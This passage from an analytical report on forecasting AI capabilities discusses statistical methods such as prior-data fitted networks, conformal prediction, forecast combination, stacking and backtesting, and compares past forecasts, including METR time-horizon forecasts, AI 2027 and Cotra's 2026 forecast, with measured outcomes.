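Another option is to train a neural network on many complete curves to learn how they usually continue. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with artificial curves in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. A prior-data fitted network is given the first part of a curve sampled from a prior and learns to predict the rest. After enough examples, its output approximates the Bayesian forecast under that prior. The forecaster therefore needs to be able to sample curves from the prior, but doesn't need to write it as a formula.

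Lee and colleagues trained their model on 1.6 million curves of three kinds. The first falls smoothly, the second falls with one to three breaks, and the third falls, rises and falls again. The third kind imitates "double descent", where error temporarily rises as the system or its training data grows. Each falling piece is either a shifted power law or a curve that starts flat and then becomes a power law. They set the prior by hand so that its curves looked like real ones.

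They then compared the network with fitted formulas and with some of the flexible methods described above. The errors below are typical errors in the natural logarithm, so 0.03 means about 3%. "Best formula" means the single formula that did best on that dataset.

| Real curves | Number | Network | Best formula | Gaussian process | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.197 | 0.551 |
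| Language tasks and small GPT systems | 44 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.067 | 0.159 |
| Large collection of language systems | 192 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.241 |
| Double descent | 16 | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.143 | 0.238 |

The Gaussian process, even with a kernel learned by a neural network, did much worse than the formulas because it was flexible but lacked the right prior. A richer prior also helped only on the more complex curves. Adding curves that rise and fall again to the prior cut the network's error on double descent from 0.051 to 0.033, but raised it on the simpler language curves from 0.015 to 0.019.

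The network's intervals are less impressive than its point forecasts. Its calibration score was the best in three of the four groups, but the scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. The paper's formula defines the score as the average squared gap between stated and observed frequencies, which implies typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points.

For a forecaster, the most important choice Lee and colleagues made was where to cut the training curves. When a falling curve had breaks, they always placed the cut in its last piece, after all the breaks, so the network never had to predict a new break in a falling curve. They explain that almost anything could happen after such a break, and that preparing for it would produce excessive uncertainty and poor predictions. They made an exception for rising curves, because experience shows that these eventually turn down again.

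This is a sensible way to get a low average error, and the tests support it. But the intervals rest on the assumption that there will be no unforeseen break. In one double-descent example, the network was given only the first fall and missed the rise that followed, which Lee and colleagues describe as inherently difficult to predict. Forecasters who worry about a new training method or a shortage of computing power have this kind of case in mind.

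*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a forecasting network, NeuNeu, on real training runs instead of artificial curves. The 144 runs are of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks. For a new run, NeuNeu uses the accuracy over the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the language model gives to individual tokens of a sample text, to predict accuracy over the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss to accuracy. Its 80% intervals were also well calibrated overall, containing 77.6% of outcomes.

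The hardest tests used families of AI systems absent from the training data. One family combines transformer and recurrent layers, and some of the systems have up to 12 billion parameters. The logistic curves and broken power laws had errors about four times as large on these families as on repeat runs of familiar systems. NeuNeu was still the most accurate, by a wider margin than before.

The parametric curves had the advantage of receiving the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. But they used one fixed relation between loss and accuracy for each task, while NeuNeu was given the new system's accuracy so far. When the researchers removed the token probabilities and left only this accuracy record, about 90% of NeuNeu's improvement over the logistic curves remained. Much of the fourfold increase may therefore come from applying an old loss-to-accuracy curve to a new model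 family, which often fails, rather than from the S-shape itself.

NeuNeu needs no formula, but it assumes that new runs will resemble old ones. That is reasonable when thousands of recorded accuracy curves are available, but forecasts over calendar time are based on only one history of AI progress, with no completed example of the period being forecast.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval around an existing forecast. In its simplest form, the forecaster fits any statistical model to part of the data and records how far its predictions miss on the rest, the calibration set. With 19 calibration errors, the largest becomes the margin for the next prediction. If the next error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, it has a one in 20 chance of being the largest, so the interval contains the outcome at least 95% of the time. This coverage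 holds even if the statistical model is badly wrong, though a bad model gives wide intervals.

The guarantee requires exchangeability. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) defines the calibration and new data as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Exam scores from students picked at random are exchangeable, but a series with a trend isn't, because shuffling the dates would destroy the trend. Subtracting a fitted trend helps only if the remaining errors have no pattern over time.

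Suppose a forecaster fits a line to years 0 to 2 of the invented curve and calibrates it on years 2 to 4. With many systems, the line's shortfall grows from 0.07 doublings at year 2 to 0.87 at year 4. Allowing for scatter, the 95% conformal margin is about 1.0 doublings. This margin is far too narrow at year 8, when the line is 4.87 doublings too low, because the calibration errors came from forecasts at most two years ahead and the new forecast is for six years ahead. A finite 95% interval also needs at least 19 calibration errors, and most capability trends have too few data points to set that many aside.

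Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drops the exchangeability requirement. It adjusts the intervals after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate that the method uses to set the current interval, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α and γ both at 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0475, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0025. One miss therefore offsets 19 hits.

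Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run miss rate approaches α whatever process produces the data. The reason is that αₜ can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the adjustments must nearly cancel. Over T outcomes, the miss rate is within

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

of the target. With α₁ also at 0.05, this is 20/T. After 20 outcomes the limit is 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing, and bringing it down to 5 points takes 400 outcomes. At ten notable AI systems a year, that would be 40 years. A larger γ shortens the wait but makes the intervals jump more after each outcome.

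The guarantee also concerns only the average. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that the updates depend only on the record of hits and misses. When αₜ falls below 0 the interval becomes infinite, and when it rises above 1 the interval is empty. A method that gave infinite intervals 95% of the time and empty ones the other 5% would meet a 95% long-run coverage target exactly, but it would be useless. Gibbs and Candès strengthen the method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) with bounds on its performance over shorter stretches. The forecaster doesn't need to know the size of the shift in advance, but the bounds still describe averages over a stretch.

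Adaptive intervals work well for repeated forecasts with quick feedback, such as predicting the score of each developer's next release. A forecast made in year 4 for year 8 gets no feedback until year 8, so the method cannot correct it in time.

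## Combining forecasts from several models

A forecaster can fit several curves and combine their forecasts instead of choosing one. In economics, epidemiology and business forecasting, combined forecasts are usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in them, and a simple average is hard to improve on. For AI capabilities, combining forecasts limits the damage from picking the wrong curve and can give more realistic uncertainty intervals. But it doesn't remove errors that all the forecasts share, and there are many of these when the curves are fitted to the same few AI systems.

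### Why averaging reduces error

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the result could have a lower mean squared error than either set. The explanation starts from the variance of a weighted sum. Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, so that their errors average zero, and let the errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

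w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With this weight, the variance is

σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With the best weights, the variance of a combination of two forecasts is never larger than the variance of the better forecast, because the forecaster could always give that forecast all the weight. If both variances equal 1 and the correlation is ρ, the best weight is one half and the combined variance is (1 + ρ)/2. For N forecasts with variance 1 and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the combined variance is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

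| Correlation between errors | Two forecasts | Five forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

If forecast errors have a correlation of 0.9, combining even an unlimited number of forecasts reduces the typical error by only 5%. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research, that forecasters' errors are often highly correlated because forecasters tend to use overlapping data and similar methods.

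These formulas assume unbiased forecasts, but a trend with the wrong functional form is biased. A different identity holds for any set of forecasts, biased or not:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts around their average

The average therefore does at least as well as its members on average, and its advantage grows with their disagreement. It can still do worse than the best member. On the invented curve from earlier sections, the true value at year 8 is 14.4 doublings. The straight line fitted to years 0 to 4 gives 10.93, and continuing the slope at year 4 gives 12.8. Their average, 11.9, is 2.5 doublings too low, which is better than the line (3.5 too low) but worse than the continued slope (1.6 too low). Averaging helps most when forecasts miss on opposite sides of the truth, and here both are too low because they miss the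 continuing acceleration.

### The record in other fields

The largest body of evidence on combining forecasts comes from forecasting competitions. In the M4 competition, teams submitted forecasts for 100,000 time series. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. The winner, a hybrid of statistical methods and machine learning, was close to 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, which was itself a combination. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat that benchmark.

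The two most accurate M4 methods also had 95% intervals with about the right coverage, which is unusual. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examined the 1,001 series of an earlier contest. For most series and methods, the share of points outside the intervals was about right for the data used in fitting but much too high for forecasts. To address this problem, the team that came second in M4 built its intervals by combining the 95% bounds of three basic methods, according to *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019).

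The COVID-19 pandemic tested combined forecasts in real time. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes a hub, set up by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a university laboratory, that collected forecasts from more than 90 teams and combined the latest ones every week. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. Their error measure penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. The baseline model predicted that weekly deaths would stay at the latest figure, with a margin based on past weekly changes.

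| Forecast | Error relative to the baseline | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| Best individual model | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| Median of the 26 individual models | 0.89 | 78% | 40% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |

The combined forecast was only slightly more accurate than the best individual model, but nobody knew in advance which model would be best. The combined forecast ranked first less often than any individual model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time.

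The combined forecast did worse when the trend changed. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and so did the combined forecast. During some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. Across the teams that covered all 50 states, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead.

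### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Wang and colleagues report that simple averages of forecasts often beat averages that use weights estimated from past errors. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory the best weights do at least as well as equal weights. The usual explanation is that the possible gain is small and the weights are hard to estimate.

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5. The best weights, about 70% and 30%, give a combined variance of 0.88, while equal weights give 0.93. A forecaster who knew the variances and correlation exactly would therefore reduce the error variance by only about 5% compared with equal weighting.

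Larger gains require more extreme weights, which depend heavily on the estimated correlation. Suppose the second forecast's errors are typically 1.5 times as large as the first's and the estimated correlation is 0.9. The formula then gives the better forecast a weight of 1.64 and the worse one −0.64. If the estimate is right, the negative weight makes sense because the two forecasts usually err in the same direction and the worse one tends to err further, so the gap between them shows which way to correct the better one. The combined variance would be 0.78, compared with 1.00 for the better forecast alone. But if the true correlation is 0.6, the same weights give a variance of 1.71, which is worse than using the better forecast alone or equal weights, which give 1.26. With only eight past forecasts, a true correlation of 0.6 can produce estimates anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9.

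Wang and colleagues recommend a simple average, or weights that ignore correlations, when the historical record is short. They add that a structural break hurts estimated weights more than equal ones, because estimated weights reflect how well each method did before the break. Estimated weights can work well when there is enough data, as they did for the second-placed M4 team, which learned them from a very large collection of series.

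### Three ways to average

Forecasters can combine central estimates, quantiles or probabilities. Averaging central estimates gives a single date with no interval. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the forecasts' 10th percentiles, the mean of their 20th percentiles and so on. Pooling takes the mean of the forecasts' probabilities for each outcome.

Suppose one forecaster is certain that an event will happen in 2029 and another is certain of 2033. Averaging their quantiles gives a 100% chance of 2031, a year that both rule out. Pooling gives 2029 and 2033 a 50% chance each.

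If forecast i has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the variance of the pool is

Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the weighted average of the means. The first term is the average uncertainty within the forecasts, and the second is the disagreement between them. Quantile averaging leaves out the second term. For normal distributions, it simply averages the standard deviations.

Wang and colleagues cite theoretical and empirical work that generally favours quantile averaging, because a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide. If each forecaster's stated uncertainty already covers the reasons the others disagree, pooling counts those reasons twice. Pooling works better when the individual forecasts are overconfident. Pooling seems the better choice for fitted trends, because each trend's interval assumes its own functional form is right. The disagreement between the trends is evidence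 about the uncertainty those intervals leave out.

### Pooling the 125-year dates

Moss's dates for a 125-year horizon in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* illustrate the difference. We can approximate each forecast with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the width of the published 95% interval divided by 3.92. The table gives equal weight to the three curves that reach the threshold.

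| Forecast | Mean date | Standard deviation | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | July 2032 | 0.6 years | 2.3 years |
| Quadratic trend | December 2029 | 0.9 years | 3.7 years |
| Power law | June 2030 | 1.0 years | 4.1 years |
| Quantile average | December 2030 | 0.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Pool | December 2030 | 1.4 years | 5.0 years |

The average variance within the three forecasts is 0.77 and the variance between their means is 1.25. These add up to 2.02, which gives the pool a standard deviation of 1.4 years. Disagreement about the shape of the trend accounts for more than 60% of the pool's variance. The pool's 95% interval runs from May 2028 to May 2033 and is more than twice as wide as the linear trend's.

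The normal approximation is rough. The quadratic trend's published interval extends 17 months before its mean and 27 months after, so the pooled forecast probably gives late dates too little weight.

With equal weights, the combined forecast also depends on how the forecaster lists the candidates. Acceleration gets two thirds of the weight only because two of the three candidates, the quadratic and the fitted power law, imply it. If the forecaster gives half the weight to the linear trend and a quarter to each of the others, the mean moves from December 2030 to May 2031.

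Moss's fourth curve, the saturating trend, almost never reaches 125 years. Adding it to the pool puts probability on "never", so the pooled forecast has no mean date. If the forecaster substitutes a distant date for "never", the mean depends on the date chosen. With equal weights on the four curves, the mean is 2048 if that date is 2100 and 2073 if it is 2200.

Quantiles and probabilities don't have this problem. In the table, the saturating trend has no chance of reaching 125 years, and the other three trends split the remaining weight equally.

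| Weight on the saturating trend | Median date | Chance of reaching 125 years by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | November 2030 | 53% |
| 10% | February 2031 | 48% |
| 25% | October 2031 | 40% |
| 40% | July 2032 | 32% |

With equal weights on all four curves, the 10th percentile is April 2029 and the 70th is January 2033, but the 90th is "never". If the saturating trend had more than half the weight, the median would also be "never". A forecaster who reports only a mean or median of the dates on which the threshold is reached therefore leaves out an important part of the forecast, the probability that it is never reached.

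### Bayesian model averaging

Forecasters can use Bayesian model averaging to calculate weights instead of assigning them. The method averages the models' forecasts, weighting each by the probability that its model is the true one, given the data. That probability is proportional to the model's prior probability times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model, averaged over the prior for its parameters.

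Bayesian model averaging works well if one of the candidate models is true. If none is, the weight still moves towards a single model as data accumulate. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) demonstrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates have the same standard deviation, but their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so all of them are wrong.

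The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference between their means. It is 0.08 for the candidate with mean 3 and 0.18 for the one with mean 4. Each observation therefore adds 0.10 on average to the log-odds of the first over the second. The typical odds are 2.7 to 1 after 10 observations, about 150 to 1 after 50, and about 22,000 to 1 after 100. The combined forecast then puts nearly all its weight on a mean of 3, although the data clearly show that the mean is between 3 and 4.

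The weights have other problems even in small samples. If the forecaster lists the same model twice, its total weight relative to the others doubles. The weights also depend on priors that barely affect the forecasts. Yao and colleagues give an example in which making an already vague prior ten times wider leaves the fit almost unchanged but cuts the model's posterior probability to about a tenth. A forecaster comparing a straight line with a quadratic could therefore greatly reduce the quadratic's weight by choosing a wider prior for its bend.

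### Stacking

Stacking chooses weights by how well the combination predicts. It doesn't try to estimate which model is true. For each observation i, the forecaster fits every model to all the other observations and records the probability that model k gives to the omitted value yᵢ. The weights are the non-negative numbers, summing to one, that maximise

Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ × p(yᵢ | the other data, model k) )

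Because the logarithm applies to the combined probability, stacking can give weight to a model that predicts well where the others predict badly, even if its overall score is lower. In the example with a true mean of 3.4, stacking puts roughly 60% of the weight on the candidate with mean 3 and 40% on the one with mean 4 when data are plentiful, which reduces the divergence from the truth from 0.08 to about 0.01. Listing a model twice does not change the combined forecast.

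The mixture of the two candidates is still not exactly right, because it is always wider than the true distribution. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats the general point that no weighted average of the candidates can reproduce a true distribution that arises in some other way.

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking over Bayesian model averaging when the true model is not among the candidates. They warn that stacking can be unstable in small samples, and found their approximation to the leave-one-out scores poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. A quadratic trend with unknown scatter has four parameters, so by this standard it needs at least 20 AI systems, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to 15.

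Yao and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which exponentiates each model's total leave-one-out score to get its weight. Moss's four curves had scores within about 6 points of one another, which Moss considered too close to distinguish the curves. But e⁶ is about 400, so this method could give the best-scoring curve about 400 times the weight of the worst. Yao and colleagues reduced such overconfidence by randomly reweighting the observations many times and averaging the resulting weights, but they still found stacking better.

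None of these methods avoids the main difficulty with extrapolation. Leave-one-out scores hardly test extrapolation, so they are weak evidence about how to weight the curves for a forecast of 2032.

### How well the evidence transfers to AI

The competitions cover many forecasts with known outcomes. *The M4 Competition* compared 61 methods on 100,000 series, and Cramer and colleagues had up to 17,006 outcomes for each model. Nobody has the outcome of even one forecast of a 125-year horizon, so forecasters can't use past cases to estimate the correlation between their errors, let alone reliable weights. The COVID-19 teams also saw new data every week and could score the forecasts in the main comparison within four weeks. An error in a six-year forecast can grow for much longer before anyone notices it.

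There is still a good argument for combining forecasts that doesn't depend on the competition record. Suppose one of Moss's three crossing dates is exactly right, and each is equally likely to be that one. A forecaster who picks a date at random has a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 1.6 years, compared with 1.1 years for a forecaster who averages all three.

This comparison assumes that the right date is among the candidates. Moss fits all the curves to the same tasks and AI systems, and treats the human task times as exact. If those times are wrong, all the dates could be off in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't correct the error. The pool's standard deviation of 1.4 years includes disagreement about the shape of the trend but not these shared errors.

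The candidate models also leave out some plausible futures. The linear trend has a doubling time of 4.3 months and takes a little over six years from early 2026 to reach a time horizon of 125 years. If the doubling time returned to the seven months expected in *METR Time Horizons*, the same growth would take about ten years, until around 2036. The pool gives almost no probability to that year because three of its curves reach the 125-year horizon by about 2034 and the fourth never does.

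Wang and colleagues recommend using different types of model and different sources of information so that the forecasts' errors are less alike. For AI capabilities, that could mean adding a forecast based on the supply of computing power, or a forecast by people who have studied the limits of current training methods. Another curve fitted to the same time horizons would probably add much less.

If the forecaster adds a slower trend centred on 2036, with a standard deviation of one year, and gives all five curves equal weight, the median moves from October 2031 to July 2032. About 20% of the probability now falls in the middle and late 2030s, where no reweighting of the original four curves could have put it.

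## How past trend forecasts compared with outcomes

Past forecasts of AI capabilities have missed in both directions, and there are too few to show how often outcomes fall within the stated intervals. Simple trends were more accurate than some bolder forecasts in 2025 but predicted slower progress than occurred in early 2026. Measurements of the strongest AI systems are now so imprecise that forecasters may never learn whether their forecasts were right.

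### Backtests with a moving cutoff

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the past. The forecaster picks a cutoff date, fits the curve only to data from before it, forecasts what came next and records the errors, then moves the cutoff forward and repeats. Each new fit uses either all the earlier data (an expanding window) or only the most recent data (a rolling window). A strict backtest also uses the scores as they stood at the cutoff, without later corrections.

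A backtest is informative only about forecasts of similar length. Take the invented trend from earlier sections, y = t + 0.1t² doublings. The best straight line over years 0 to c falls short of it, h years after the cutoff, by

0.1 × (ch + h² + c²/6)

With cutoffs at years 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, forecasts six months ahead are too low by 0.19, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.40 doublings. These errors look harmless because individual systems scatter by 0.3 doublings. The only warning in the backtest is that the errors all have the same sign and keep growing. A four-year forecast from year 4 is too low by 3.47 doublings.

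### Scoring intervals and distributions

The simplest score is coverage:

coverage = outcomes inside their intervals / number of forecasts

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals, is a noisy measure in small samples. With ten independent forecasts, well-calibrated 80% intervals contain six or fewer outcomes about 12% of the time, and intervals whose true coverage is only 60% contain eight or more about 17% of the time. A forecaster can also get 100% coverage by making every interval very wide.

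Proper scoring rules remove that incentive, because their expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. One of them, pinball loss, scores a single quantile. If q is the forecast for quantile τ and y is the outcome, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) otherwise

The table compares two time-horizon forecasts that have the same median. It gives the average loss over the three quantiles, in doublings, and lower is better.

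| 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles | Loss if the outcome is 30 hours | Loss if the outcome is 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 24 and 40 hours | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 6, 24 and 96 hours | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The wider forecast does worse when the outcome is near the median and better when it is far away.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. It is twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles, and also equals

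E|X − y| − ½ × E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 2029 and 2033 a 50% chance each, and the event happens in 2029. The average distance from the outcome is two years and the average distance between two draws is also two years, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1 year. A forecaster who was certain of 2031 would score 2 years, because for a single date the CRPS is just the absolute error.

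### Why there are few independent tests

A forecaster who moves the data cutoff every month can collect dozens of errors, but the forecast periods overlap. Two-year forecasts made one month apart share 23 of their 24 months. If each month brings an independent surprise, the errors of the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.96. METR's original series of time horizons runs from 2019 to May 2026. Even if one year of data were enough for the first fit, the series would allow only three two-year tests that don't overlap.

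Those tests also depend on a few frontier systems. One unusually strong release, or one bad measurement, affects every forecast scored against it.

Holding out tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian did, helps in choosing a success curve for existing systems but not a trend for future ones, so it does not solve this problem.

### Backtests of benchmark scores

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in training compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. A smaller error is expected for the combined score because errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average. Using such a fit to forecast scores for a given date also requires predicting how much compute developers will use.

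Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods on 38 AI systems and six benchmarks. They sorted the systems by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The final scores count only frontier systems, those that no system with an earlier date (or less compute) had beaten.

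Two of the methods fit an S-curve directly to compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it to a benchmark score with an S-curve. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, or the first weighted combination of benchmark scores from Ruan and colleagues' method. The table shows the typical errors in percentage points.

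| Intermediate measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The extra step improved the forecasts from release dates, but adding Elo made the forecasts from compute much worse. This happened even though straight lines fitted the intermediate measures well, with R-squared above 0.91 in every case. Pimpale and colleagues do not report how often the outcomes in these tests fell within their forecast intervals. Some of the test windows lasted only two months, and they acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

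Pimpale and colleagues also forecast future scores, using release dates and Elo ratings. For January 2026 they predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, for AI systems with the best available tools and prompts. The best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 62.2% at the time. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about six points too high. A forecast of no progress would have been about 19 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, if anything, because most of their data predated reasoning systems.

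The date intervals differ in width, so some provide a stronger test of the forecasting method than others. The 95% interval for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that an outcome inside it would be little evidence of the method's quality.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH

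Human judgement doesn't reliably correct for a forecast that uses the wrong curve. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors released MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, in 2021, when the AI systems they tested scored at most 6.9%. They calculated that reaching 40% would take about 10^35 parameters if accuracy kept rising linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

Later that year Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, commissioned predictions from experienced forecasters. Their median for June 2022 was 12.7%. That month Google announced that its Minerva system, with 540 billion parameters, had scored 50.3%. The result was far outside the forecasters' 90% interval and close to the 52% they had forecast for 2025.

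Google trained Minerva on a large amount of mathematical text and prompted it to write out its reasoning. Its 50.3% score also depended on taking the most common of many answers to each problem; with one answer per problem, it scored 33.6%. The extrapolation from system size held the training data and the method of answering fixed. The forecasters could consider changes in both, but gave them too little weight.

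### When the simple trend did better

The more ambitious forecasts for 2025 overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress that year because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Such progress might have produced a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong).

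A commenter there compared the 25 minutes with the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which reached about four hours by the end of 2025. Another pointed out that in the scenario, SWE-bench Verified scores reached 85% by the end of August. The best actual score was then about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out.

The table compares these forecasts with constant doubling times, calculated afterwards. Greenblatt's estimates are 210 days for the historical rate and 135 days for 2025.

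| Forecast | Date and success rate | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid-progress scenario | August 2025, 50% | 8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 210-day doubling from o1 | August 2025, 50% | 1.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| *AI 2027*, superexponential | End of 2025, 80% | 4 hours | Little over 1 hour (February 2026) |
| 210-day doubling from GPT-5 | February 2026, 50% | 4.2 hours | 12 hours |
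| 135-day doubling from GPT-5 | February 2026, 50% | 5.8 hours | 12 hours |

For August 2025, the historical trend was 0.6 doublings too low and the rapid-progress scenario was 1.8 doublings too high. Six months later, the historical trend was 1.5 doublings too low and the faster trend was one doubling too low. METR's switch to a new task suite accounts for part of the later gap. These results, like those of forecasting competitions in other fields, support using the simple trend as a baseline, but they don't justify assuming that it will always be the most accurate.

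### One forecast, different outcomes

By November 2026, assessments of *AI 2027* conflicted. Mowshowitz judged that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam found that the scenario's 80% time horizons were 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 114 times as long as those Google measured on its own.

Both could be right, because one is about the speed of research and the other is about the length of tasks that AI systems complete reliably. Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. Naam discusses the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Disputes like this can arise when a forecast does not specify how to measure the outcome.

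Forecasts of Epoch's capability index can also be compared with outcomes. Ho and colleagues' trend was 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If the 1.4-fold speed-up in METR's fit across all developers applies to Epoch's scale, the index has since risen by about 0.77 units a year, which is above the interval. This comparison is rough because METR used a different version of the index.

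### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what the longest 50% time horizon of any AI system would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The leading system at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set the median above that trend in case recent growth was faster than the long-run rate.

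METR's early estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the central estimate is right, more than half of the doublings Cotra expected for the year had happened within two and a half months of Opus 4.5's release. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Growing from 12 hours in February to 100 hours by then would require a doubling about every three and a half months.

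Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra suspects such long projects are largely collections of shorter tasks. If so, time horizons could rise very quickly once AI systems can manage tasks of about 80 hours.

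With less than a month of 2026 left, the January forecast looks too low, but METR's original measurements cannot confirm this. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Nearly all of Cotra's 15-to-40-hour range lies above that limit. METR also cautions that the list is not a complete record of the most capable systems, and in May it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published new results that include longer tasks, so comparing the forecast with them would reflect both AI progress and the change of test.

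An indirect estimate also suggests that the best 50% horizon has already passed Cotra's median. Naam cites a conversion from Epoch's index that puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, and a system's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon. But the conversion extends a fitted relation well beyond the horizons METR could measure reliably, and Naam cites the figure to dispute it. The 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes.

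### Forecast error and measurement error

The gap between a forecast and a published measurement has two parts:

forecast − measured = (forecast − true) + (true − measured)

If Cotra's range is treated as a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is about 0.84 doublings, compared with about 0.93 for the Opus 4.6 interval. The uncertainty about a single existing system was therefore slightly larger than Cotra's uncertainty about the best system almost a year later. If the two uncertainties are independent, their variances add.

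Noise in the test can make a forecaster look overconfident. If Cotra's 60% range of 15 to 40 hours were exactly right for the true horizon, and METR's year-end measurement were as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6, the forecast uncertainty and measurement error together would have a standard deviation of 1.25 doublings. The published figure would then fall within Cotra's range only 43% of the time. A 60% range for the published figure would have to be about 12 to 50 hours.

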